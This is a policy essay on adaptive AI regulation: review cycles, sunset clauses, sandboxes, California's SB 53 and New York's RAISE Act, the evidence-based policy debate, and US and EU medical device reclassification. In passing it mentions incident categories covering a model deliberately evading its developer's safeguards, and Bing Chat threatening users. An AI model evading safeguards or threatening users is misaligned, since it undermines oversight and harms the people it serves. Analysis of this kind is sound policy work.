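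Colorado also shows a limit of the procedures that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe. Requirements to consult and give reasons can restrain an agency, but in Colorado the governor who had signed the law pushed to change it, and the legislature that had written it could amend it.

### Whether more decision points make capture easier

Learning-based governance gives lobbyists more occasions to ask for changes. The AI Act already allows several such occasions after its adoption, and large companies have used them. In 2025 they pressed the Commission to weaken a code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to a Corporate Europe Observatory report covered in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called one draft "regulatory overreach".

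Technical committees can favour companies even more than parliaments do, because taking part requires regular work. A participant in standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory that members need to spend hours on it every week, that large companies employ whole teams for it, and that consultants need not disclose their clients. This is one anonymous account, but the staffing problem is plausible, since a union can more easily organise a campaign around one vote than send an engineer to meetings for three years.

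Later decisions don't always favour industry. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines may make the Article 6(3) exemption narrower than many providers expected, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). If the final version keeps the narrower exemption, officials will have reversed some of what companies gained in 2023.

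What happens to an exemption after a company wins it matters more than the number of decisions. If lobbyists have a 30% chance of winning an unjustified exemption each time lawmakers consider a category, we can compare the expected number of years it lasts under each approach over a 12-year period.

| Arrangement | Expected years of unjustified exemption |
|---|---|
| One decision, never reopened | 3.6 |
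| A new decision every three years, with exemptions lapsing unless renewed | 3.6 |
| A new decision every three years, with exemptions permanent once won | 6.7 |

In an invented example, every decision is equally open to pressure and has a 30% chance of producing an unjustified exemption. If lawmakers decide once for 12 years, there is a 30% chance that the exemption lasts the whole time. If they decide afresh every three years, the chance is 30% in each period, so the average is the same, but an error is less likely to last all 12 years. If they decide every three years but exemptions are permanent once won, the chance that one exists rises from 30% in the first period to 51%, 66% and 76% in the next three. If unions and civil rights groups can afford to attend only the first decision, the chance of an unjustified exemption will rise at later ones, and even deciding afresh each time will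 do worse than a fixed list.

A learning-based regime has one possible advantage that the arithmetic leaves out. Requiring companies to report failures and test results can narrow the gap in knowledge that makes regulators easier to capture. A regulator with three years of data on whom CV-screening tools reject is harder to mislead than one relying on the sellers' descriptions. That advantage disappears if companies choose which results to report, or if reviews give more weight to the companies' complaints than to the results.

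## How learning-based governance works

Company reports help a regulator only if someone studies them and someone has the power to act on the findings. Learning-based governance therefore runs in a cycle. Companies report information under a light duty, an analyst works out what it means, and a trigger requires officials to change the rule or confirm it.

Suppose a government isn't sure whether CV-screening tools belong in a high-risk category. It requires every seller to register its tool and to report each year what share of applicants in each age group the tool rejected. A statistics office compares these rates with those of employers who screen by hand. The law gives the regulator three years to either put the tools in the high-risk category or drop the reporting duty.

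Any of these steps can fail. Sellers may not know applicants' ages, and the statistics office may have no money for the comparison. Without a deadline, the regulator can leave the question open for years. If only the legislature can change the category, it may stay the same even after a clear finding.

The first step also depends on a guess, because the government has to choose what sellers report before it knows which harms matter. If it asks only for figures on age, for example, those figures won't show that a tool rejects people with foreign surnames. Learning-based governance therefore needs some early categories of its own, though a badly designed reporting form is usually easier to correct than a badly drawn list of high-risk uses.

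### Planned adaptation in US regulation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US federal programmes in which the government had committed in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that review. Of the 32 candidates they assembled, mostly in environment, health and safety, five met this definition of "planned adaptation".

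More than half of the candidates failed an earlier test, because either the researchers could not confirm that the agency had carried out its plan or the changes were minor. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. A few other programmes changed rules without studying their effects, and several studied effects without changing any rules. The US road safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case of anyone using them to adjust a rule.

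Five out of 32 is not a success rate, because the researchers found many of their candidates by asking lawyers and officials, and they accept that they may have missed some. The sample could also be biased towards successes, since people tend to remember the programmes that agencies are proud of. A random sample of federal rules might show a lower rate.

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) air quality standards are the fullest example. In 1977 Congress added a last-minute requirement to review each standard every five years. EPA staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the limit. For airborne particles, Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

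That research changed the category as well as the limit. The first standard covered all suspended particles, because officials were worried about visible black smoke. When studies tied illness to smaller particles, the EPA switched to those under 10 micrometres across and later set a limit for those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for roughly two-thirds of the benefits of all US regulation. Even so, the EPA repeatedly missed its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders.

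All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide on the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. After cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight in 1974, critics charged that the aviation agency and the manufacturer had resisted the board's earlier recommendations, and Congress made the board independent the following year. By the time of the survey, the board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had adopted over 80% of them. This arrangement suits accidents that nobody can overlook, but harm from AI can go unnoticed, since a rejected job applicant may never find out that software was involved.

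Drug safety was a weaker case. The Food and Drug Administration relied on doctors to report side effects after a drug went on sale, but a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, doubt their own choice of treatment, and find time to write a report. The two nutrition programmes in the survey had a problem later in the cycle. Scientists used to revise the recommended intakes of vitamins and minerals about every five years, but after core funding ended in 1995, they could revise them only when several sponsors agreed to pay.

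Agencies rarely volunteer for this kind of review. Officials told the researchers that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. Congress imposed the air quality reviews. Companies don't push for reviews much either, and McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one. Scheduled reviews can encourage research, though. Researchers and their funders have little reason to study a question that a government has closed permanently, but they may study it if they know that officials will reopen it in 2030.

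### Reviews, expiry dates and automatic triggers

In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener counted at least 20 US federal statutes that require a review at fixed intervals and at least 20 more that ask for one "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies follow these instructions inconsistently. Bennear and Wiener's interviews suggested that a review is more likely to happen when a statute requires it and specifies the interval. The statutes seldom include a reason for choosing five years rather than three or eight.

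Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where knowledge changes quickly and less frequent where each review costs a lot. In a simple model of this trade-off, each review costs C, including the cost of the uncertainty it causes companies. In the model, a rule fits perfectly after each review, and the yearly cost of its poor fit then grows by d every year. With a review every T years, the average yearly cost is C/T + dT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2C/d). The table uses invented figures, with C at €2 million.

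| Interval between reviews | Slow change (d = €0.16 million) | Faster change (d = €1 million) | Very fast change (d = €4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €2.08 million | €2.5 million | €4.0 million |
| 2 years | €1.16 million | €2.0 million | €5.0 million |
| 5 years | €0.80 million | €2.9 million | €10.4 million |
| 10 years | €1.00 million | €5.2 million | €20.2 million |

A five-year review interval like the EPA's is the best choice in the slow field but costs more than twice the minimum in the fastest one. This supports the view in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) that "one-and-done" rules suit generative AI badly. But the model assumes that every review finds the right answer, and evidence about AI's effects may arrive too slowly for frequent reviews to do so. If it takes three years to learn which applicants CV-screening tools reject, annual reviews will mostly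 repeat the previous year's guess.

A sunset clause is a stronger trigger than a review, because the rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The clause gives both sides a reason to collect evidence before the vote, though it produces none itself. It also favours whoever wants the rule to end. If the duty to report rejections lapses after four years, sellers only have to stall the renewal, while groups that represent applicants need to win a majority. If an exemption lapses instead, the sellers need the majority. A regular date isn't enough for planned adaptation. The five-year cycle of US farm legislation was a candidate in the 2010 survey but did not qualify.

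Lawmakers can also write future adjustments into the rule from the start. Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, call this "intrinsic" adaptive regulation, because the adjustment needs no further action from the regulator. Their example is a carbon market run by a group of US states, where a reserve releases extra permits when the price passes a set level. Under "planned" adaptive regulation, the regulator has to act again. In their framework, intrinsic regulation makes sense when lawmakers expect the balance of costs and benefits to shift considerably and already have enough data to set the thresholds.

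For CV-screening tools, a law could impose the full high-risk duties on any product whose rejection rates for two groups differ by more than 20 percentage points. The duties would apply without another vote, so lobbyists would have one less chance to intervene. However, lawmakers would have to know in advance that 20 points is the right threshold, and a seller could avoid the duties by adjusting its product until the gap was 19 points.

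Rules also change outside scheduled reviews, after a public scandal. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Its preamble cites the widespread use of such systems since the Act's adoption. The Act already required a regular review of its list of bans, but much of the evidence for this ban came from harm to victims. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, more than two years after the Act's publication.

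### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests its product under the regulator's supervision for a limited period. The two agree on a plan for the test, which often caps the number of users. The regulator sees how the product behaves outside the laboratory and which requirements the company can't interpret. Clarifying those requirements could spare companies some of the delay that Stern found among medical device pioneers.

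The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. According to the European Parliament timeline, the deadline is now 2 August 2027, four months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A country that opens its sandbox at the deadline will have little time to pass on lessons before companies have to comply. A national authority can use what it learns in its own advice and enforcement, but it has to persuade the European Commission to change Annex III.

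Small trials also miss rare harms. If a CV tool makes no serious error with 300 applicants, its true error rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would make 10,000 serious errors among a million applicants. Trials may also leave out the worst products, since the companies that make them have little reason to volunteer.

A cap on users at least limits the damage, and it is simple to enforce. A company whose early results look good will want to expand, and its confidence may grow faster than its evidence. With a fixed cap, the regulator doesn't need to judge whether that confidence is justified until the company asks for more users.

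### Disclosure and incident reports in California and New York

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened an expert group, and a new disclosure bill, SB 53, was intended to implement its recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the state enacted it on 29 September 2025.

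SB 53 covers "frontier" developers, companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. The largest must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists further duties, including an annual review of the framework, a public report on each new model, and a quarterly assessment of the risks from models used internally. The quarterly assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

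Developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the types of incident, including a loss of control that causes injury and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A CV tool that turns away older applicants would not count, however many people it affected. The reports can be brief. The section of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model.

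A count of such reports is hard to interpret. If it rises from four to eight in a year, models may have become more dangerous, companies may have become better at noticing problems, or people may have used the models twice as much. Officials would need figures on use and on how hard each company looks for incidents.

Outside researchers can't easily help analyse California's incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. ZwillGen describes annual anonymised summaries, due from 1 January 2027. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, keeps security flaws from attackers and may make companies more candid. But it also leaves much of the analysis to an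 office that mainly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes.

California's cycle is weakest at the step from analysis to changing the law. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change which developers the law covers through regulation. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced that power with an annual report in which the state's technology department recommends changes to the legislature. The law does not require anyone to act on those recommendations. Legislators who worry about companies lobbying regulators might see this as a strength, since companies must win a public vote in the legislature to change whom the law covers.

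New York gives its regulator more discretion. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. The office could issue a regulation in response to a series of poor reports without waiting for the legislature, although it can't rewrite the statute. Developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

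The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any evidence, but New York has already revised it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), addressed her concerns. Similar definitions make compliance cheaper for companies in both states, but the two states will learn less from each other than if they had tried different approaches.

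### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom has put more effort into analysing AI than into making companies supply information. In 2023 its government left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, and gave them non-binding principles. It also founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against their list of 15 measures that produce evidence, and the UK had only one in place, the institute. The UK did not require companies to register models, report incidents or document risks. Draft legislation then seemed likely within months, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

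If companies have no duty to report information, an expert institute depends on what they agree to show it. Its tests can find a dangerous ability that a company overlooked, but they can't reveal incidents the company keeps to itself.

In its 2025 act promoting AI, Japan asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that don't. The government is to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. Japan therefore has a public body responsible for learning from harm, which is more than a voluntary code would provide, but companies face no penalty for withholding details of these cases.

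The EU did best on the same list of 15 measures, with nine fully in place and five in part. It is the jurisdiction best known for fixing categories early, but it had also written the most duties that produce evidence. The comparison predates SB 53 and counts laws on paper, including some whose duties had not begun to apply. Still, it suggests that governments that avoid early categories don't necessarily learn more, and may have fewer ways to make companies disclose information.

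### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that "highly committal" measures should meet a high standard of evidence. Acting on weaker evidence is risky. A government that bans a use or restricts a model because of a harm that never appears may deprive people of something useful, and lock-in may keep the ban in place.

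Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased in ways that waiting won't correct. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, so crude slurs in a model's output get more attention than subtle prejudice. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

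Casper and colleagues also separate two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and "process" rules limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports supply the missing knowledge. Without such rules, companies may avoid creating that knowledge. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since a plaintiff could later use an engineer's email in court.

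Bommasani and the same co-authors have since moved towards this view, or at least made clear how much of it they share. They say lawmakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited, and recognise that the tobacco industry used scientific uncertainty to prevent regulation. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harms after it, require more public disclosure and protect independent researchers from legal threats. They still want evidence of "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. Without that evidence, a government might restrict an AI model that explains how to make a weapon when controlling the sale of the materials would do more good.

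California's SB 1047 shows why the order in which rules are introduced matters. The bill combined a duty to report safety incidents with more demanding requirements, so vetoing it to wait for more evidence delayed one source of that evidence by about a year. Defenders of the veto can answer that the state didn't need the whole bill to get the reports, and that the narrower SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0.

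The remaining disagreement is mostly about who bears the risk while the evidence is incomplete. Bommasani and his co-authors suggest the two sides could agree in advance which findings would lead to which measures, even if they expect different findings. Someone who doubts that AI will help people make biological weapons could accept a strict rule that applies only if specified tests show that it does. This proposal resembles Bennear and Wiener's automatic trigger and has the same weakness, since people who disagree about the danger may also disagree about which test would prove it.

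A high-risk category falls partly on each side of this argument. Most of the duties it would bring for the CV tool, such as documentation and monitoring, concern process, so by Casper and colleagues' reasoning, a lack of evidence is no reason to wait. But they call the cost of misplaced paperwork "practically negligible" when discussing a duty to register very large AI systems, and documenting a high-risk product takes far more work. DIGITALEUROPE says a small machinery maker could save €600,000, and even a tenth of that would matter to a company with ten employees. To learn at low cost, a government could start such companies on registration and incident reports, then add the heavier duties once it knows which products need them.

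## Fifty years of revising medical device classes

The United States has been moving medical devices between classes with lighter and heavier requirements for fifty years. Before 1976, companies generally sold devices without official review. That year Congress created three risk classes and left the FDA to decide which devices belonged in each. The FDA initially placed some devices too low and others too high. In one case it chose a class that still looks right but took almost three decades to impose that class's main requirement.

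### Three classes and a shortcut

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 classify types of device rather than individual products. Tongue depressors and reading glasses are in class I, where makers follow general rules such as good manufacturing practice. Electrocardiographs and powered bone drills are in class II, where makers may also have to meet "special controls" such as performance standards or patient registries. Pacemakers and replacement heart valves are in class III. Their makers normally need premarket approval from the FDA, which requires evidence, usually including clinical data, that the device is safe and effective. These examples come from *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

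The FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014) explains that the legal definitions of the classes depend on knowledge as well as danger. A device belongs in class III if the stakes are high and there isn't enough information to say that lighter controls would keep it safe. If information is lacking but the stakes are low, it goes into class I. It belongs in class II if general rules wouldn't keep it safe but regulators know how to write special controls that would. A device can therefore move from class III to class II without a design change, because people have learned how to manage its risks.

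For devices already on sale in 1976, the FDA appointed panels of outside experts to consider the risks of each type and recommend a class. The FDA published each recommendation for comment before making a final decision. This process sorted a large market quickly. But according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review that the FDA had requested, neither the panels nor the agency assessed whether individual products were safe or effective.

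A company with a newer product could avoid premarket approval by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The new device had to have the same intended use and either the same technology or a different one that was as safe and effective and raised no new kinds of safety questions. This route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, usually requires no clinical data. According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress intended it as a "short-term expedient" while the FDA classified the devices on the market. It became the main form of review. Of about 50,000 devices listed with the FDA between late 2002 and late 2007, 31% had come through 510(k) and 1% through premarket approval, while 67% were exempt from both.

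A 1990 law confirmed that companies could compare a new device with one that had itself entered the market through 510(k). GAO points out that a device submitted in 2008 could therefore be compared with the twentieth version of something sold before 1976. If the original was unsafe, every later comparison could repeat the mistake. The Institute of Medicine found that earlier clearances were legally binding on the FDA when it judged new devices. A bad device could therefore serve as a precedent until someone removed it from the market. The Institute also found that the FDA could not use its data systems to trace the history of its decisions.

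The Institute's committee concluded that, with some exceptions, 510(k) was not designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it for class II. But it did not believe there was a public health crisis, and thought doctors' long use of the older devices justified some confidence in them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the committee also found the data on how devices performed after sale too poor for firm conclusions about their safety.

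### New devices and the De Novo route

In 1976, a device with no precedent went automatically into class III, whatever its risk. This default protected patients from unfamiliar dangers and required the company that wanted to sell the device to produce evidence. But it also treated a harmless new device the same way as a new heart valve. The maker of a harmless device had to seek full approval or persuade the FDA to reclassify it, unless the maker could present it as a version of an older one.

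In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, through which the FDA can place a new device of low or moderate risk directly in class I or II. At first, a company had to submit a 510(k) application for a device that had no equivalent, wait for the FDA to reject it, and then ask for a De Novo decision. The Institute of Medicine called the process time-consuming and difficult, but saw De Novo as a possible model for all of class II because it requires the FDA to find that the proposed controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

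The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 let companies skip the application that was bound to fail. Congress had taken 21 years to create a way out of the default class and another 15 to remove this obvious obstacle. A successful De Novo request also gives later companies a device to compare theirs with, so they benefit from the first company's work, as followers did in Stern's study.

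The 2012 law also let the FDA reclassify existing device types by administrative order instead of by regulation. The agency still has to publish a proposal, hold an expert panel meeting and consider public comments. It can act on new studies or on a new evaluation of old data, but the evidence must be scientifically valid and public, which excludes trade secrets. The FDA may therefore learn from a company's confidential application that a class is too strict but be unable to use that information to change it.

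### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal hip replacement, a metal ball moves inside a metal socket. Versions of this implant were on sale before 1976, so an expert panel had to recommend a class. In 1982 the panel advised that a performance standard would be enough to keep the implants safe, which would have put them in class II. The FDA thought there was too little information to support that conclusion and placed the implants in class III in 1987, according to its proposed order in the Federal Register (2013).

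Putting a device in class III did not by itself require premarket approval. Under the 1976 law, makers of class III devices that predated the law, or were equivalent to ones that did, could keep using 510(k) until the FDA separately required approval for that type. In 1990 Congress told the agency to decide by December 1995 which of these types should stay in class III, and then to set a schedule for requiring approval. In 1994 the FDA sorted 117 types by priority. It put metal-on-metal hips among the 15 that it believed posed an unreasonably high risk to public health, and planned to propose rules for them by 1996.

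GAO found that by October 2008 the FDA had moved 45 of the 117 types to a lower class and required approval for 53. Companies could still use the lighter 510(k) route for the remaining 19, including four of the 15 high-risk types. In the five fiscal years to September 2007, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices through 510(k), including 20 for metal-on-metal hips. The FDA's databases listed the devices in two-thirds of the 228 submissions as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk, compared with a quarter of the class II devices it cleared.

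Officials told GAO that they would deal with the remaining types as resources and priorities allowed. Review costs make that explanation plausible. In 2005 the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 on a 510(k) review and about $870,000 on a premarket approval review. At those averages, premarket approval reviews for all 228 devices would have cost about $198 million rather than $4 million, although some companies would probably have withdrawn instead of applying.

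Petitions to lower the class may also have added to the delay. The FDA rejected one for the hips in 2002, after a panel advised keeping them in class III, and received another in 2005. It was still considering the second in October 2008, and companies could keep using 510(k) in the meantime. If a petition leaves the lighter route open, a company can benefit from filing one even if it loses.

In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers to study patients who already had the implants, including the concentration of metal in their blood. In January 2013 it proposed requiring premarket approval, and in February 2016 it issued the final order. The order, *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), cites recalls and reports of problems as further reasons to review the devices. Manufacturers had until 18 May 2016 to apply for approval or stop selling the hips. By then, more than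 28 years had passed since the FDA put them in class III, and 22 since it named them a high priority.

Public opposition does not explain the last three years of that delay, since only nine commenters responded to the 2013 proposal and six generally agreed with it. The FDA issued both the proposal and the final order under the 2012 law, so the new procedure did not make the decision quick either.

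The 1995 deadline was badly designed because it applied to the agency rather than to the products, so companies lost nothing when the FDA missed it. Congress could have closed the 510(k) route to any class III device that the FDA had not reclassified by a fixed date, which would have given manufacturers a reason to press for a decision. The AI Act's high-risk duties start on a date set in law, so they don't depend on an official requiring them one product at a time, although lawmakers have already moved that date once.

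### Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh is a net-like implant that supports weak tissue. The FDA put it in class II, in a broad category that covered uses such as hernia repair. From 1992, the FDA also cleared mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop and press into the vagina. It eventually cleared more than 100 such products without creating a separate category for them.

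Surgeons can place the mesh through the abdomen or the vagina. Some patients who received it through the vagina suffered perforated organs, infection and chronic pain, and the mesh sometimes wore through the vaginal wall. In September 2011 an expert panel agreed that the safety of this use was not well established. It also found that, depending on where the surgeon placed the mesh, the operation might work no better than a repair using the patient's own tissue. The panel recommended class III for this use.

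The FDA proposed the move in May 2014 and completed it in January 2016, more than four years after the panel's advice. According to the FDA's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016), about 200 comments arrived in between, around 70 of them from patients or relatives describing complications after mesh surgery. The agency replied that these comments added no information about injuries beyond what it and the panel had already considered. The consultation let those patients put their experience on record, but the FDA learned little about the danger that it had not known in 2011.

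Consultation did let the FDA test one commenter's request to exempt certain grafts made from biological tissue. The commenter submitted 18 publications in support, but the agency found that six reported on fewer than 15 people and several others concerned different operations. It concluded that the evidence did not show the grafts to be safer than synthetic mesh, and kept them in the new category. A regulator that could reclassify products overnight might have to make such distinctions without hearing the arguments.

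The same safeguards kept the correction narrow. About 50 comments asked the FDA to reclassify other kinds of mesh too, but its proposal had not covered them. The FDA had also proposed moving the surgical instruments for these operations from class I to class II, but it postponed that decision because the 2011 panel had not discussed the instruments.

Reclassification mattered because it changed what happened when evidence was missing. In January 2016 the FDA refused to ban or recall the mesh, saying there was not enough evidence for either step. That lack of evidence had let the products stay on sale in class II, but moving them to class III required each manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The Gray Sheet's *PMA Mandate Set For Pelvic Organ Prolapse Transvaginal Mesh* (2016), a trade press report, says applications had to include clinical trials, animal studies and tests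 of the material. The FDA later ordered Boston Scientific and Coloplast to stop selling their mesh for this use.

The mesh category failed because it grouped products by what they were, while the danger depended on where surgeons implanted them. The AI Act's Annex III avoids this error by listing uses, but an unlisted use has no high-risk duties under that annex.

### Soft contact lenses

Categories that are too strict attract less attention than categories that are too lax. A patient injured by a faulty implant can complain to the regulator, but a patient who would have benefited from a device that no company developed will probably never know about it.

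The FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses from class III down to class II in 1994. The economist Parker Rogers reports in *Regulating the Innovators* (2025) that the change took nearly a decade, largely because the agency had relied on manufacturers' proprietary data. Rogers credits the change with helping to bring about a breakthrough in lens technology, including a patent worth an estimated $930 million. The estimate is based on the rise in the owner's share price when the patent was announced, so it measures what investors expected to earn rather than the benefit to lens wearers.

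| Device | Error | Official recognition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal-on-metal hips | Class III, but cleared through 510(k) | FDA makes them a high priority, 1994 | Approval required, 2016 |
| Mesh for prolapse, placed through the vagina | Class II, under a general mesh category | Panel recommends class III, 2011 | Moved to class III, 2016 |
| Daily-wear soft contact lenses | Class III | Internal FDA decision, about a decade before the change | Moved to class II, 1994 |

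Errors in both directions took a long time to correct, even after officials had recognised them. But these are well-known cases, and they don't establish how long a typical reclassification takes. They also don't show what usually happens after the FDA lowers a class, which is the question Rogers set out to answer.

### What happened when the FDA lowered a class

Rogers compared device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class with similar types that it had not. If both groups had been developing at the same pace before the change, a gap that opened afterward was probably due to it. He used three comparison groups: types with a similar record of patents or other outcomes, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved down only later. Trends in the groups had not diverged noticeably before reclassification, which supports the comparison.

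Moving a device from class III to class II usually replaces premarket approval with 510(k) clearance, while moving it from class II to class I usually removes the 510(k) requirement, so he studied the two kinds of move separately.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Increase of 140% or more | Increase of 62%, not statistically significant against his preferred controls |
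| Companies new to the field | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent records |
| Price of related outpatient procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | No consistent significant change | Hospitalisations down 61% to 71% |

Some of the percentages are large because the starting numbers were tiny. Before a move from class III to class II, an average of 0.1 new companies a year submitted a device of the affected type, so a 600% rise means about 0.7 a year. The patent percentages start from a larger number, since these device types averaged eight patents a year beforehand. Later patents also received more citations, which suggests that companies were not just filing more trivial ones.

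After a move to class II, submissions from companies with the least FDA experience rose by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced companies. This fits Stern's finding that not knowing what an application should contain causes delay. It also suggests that a strict class can protect established companies from competition, so they may have mixed feelings about lowering it.

The estimated price effect depends heavily on how Rogers linked devices to medical procedures. Using links made by a language model, he estimated that prices fell by 32%. Using links made by human experts, which covered more device types, the estimated fall was less than half as large. Both estimates suggest that prices fell, but by how much is uncertain.

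### Whether patients were less safe

Reports of serious harm fell after devices moved from class II to class I. Rogers attributes this mainly to legal liability. He argues that going through 510(k) gave companies some protection in court, so losing that protection made them more careful. Large companies, which had more assets for injured patients to claim, improved more than small ones. A later reclassification in 2015 affected devices that had no such protection to lose, and he found no improvement in their safety.

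The legal part of this explanation is open to question. According to the FDA's summary in its hip order, the Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that a 510(k) clearance did not block claims over a device's design, manufacture or warnings. Many of the moves in Rogers's sample came after that ruling. He maintains that many class II devices still had substantial protection in the 1990s, and courts may have taken time to change their practice. The lower number of injuries doesn't depend on this explanation, but policymakers who wanted to repeat the result elsewhere would need to know what caused it.

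The reassuring result for moves from class III to class II is weaker than it first appears. The main analysis rests on only 12 cases in which the FDA acted on its own initiative, so a real increase in harm could be hard to distinguish from chance. Rogers's preferred estimate points to a sizeable rise in hospitalisations. He could link only three of the 12 device types to records of medical procedures, too few to check whether more patients were being injured or just more were using the devices.

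The FDA lowered the class of these device types because it thought it could control them with lighter duties, and Rogers accepts that his results apply to the lower-risk devices within each class. They don't show what would have happened if the FDA had moved every class III device down. They also don't cover new technologies, because all the types in the study were established.

Rogers also estimates how old a device type should be before regulators relax its category. On his main measure, the predicted effect on safety turns from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves to class II and 63 years for moves to class I. The reasoning is sensible, since there has been more time to learn how older devices fail, but the statistical support is weak. When he used an alternative measure of serious harm, the relationship with age was only marginally significant for moves to class II and not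 significant for moves to class I.

Metal-on-metal hips are a difficult case for a rule based on age. They were on sale before 1976, so the type was more than 30 years old in October 2008, when the FDA was considering the second petition to lower their class. An age rule alone would have favoured the petition. Less than three years later, the FDA ordered the manufacturers to study metal in patients' blood. A device's age can indicate how long people have had to learn about it, but not whether anyone collected the evidence or whether newer versions had changed.

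### Upward moves and late deadlines in Europe

The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, mainly through general rules about features such as how long a product stays in the body. Manufacturers apply the rules themselves, and a private certifier, called a notified body, checks most products above class I.

In the 2000s the European Commission overrode the general rules for some implants. Directive 2003/12/EC moved breast implants to class III from September 2003. Directive 2005/50/EC did the same for hip, knee and shoulder replacements from September 2007, with transition periods that ran until 2009 and 2010. Europe placed artificial hips in its highest class several years before the United States required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips.

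The higher class did not prevent a major scandal. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone, although the implants had been in class III for more than six years. A higher class means closer review of the product a company describes to its certifier. It helps much less if the company sells a different product, because only inspections and injury records are likely to reveal the difference.

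Regulation (EU) 2017/745 replaced the old directives and kept these implants in class III. It also put all surgical mesh in that class, whereas the FDA had reclassified mesh for only one use. The European approach makes a dangerous use less likely to go unnoticed in a lower class, but it also imposes the strictest requirements on makers of mesh for uses with a better safety record.

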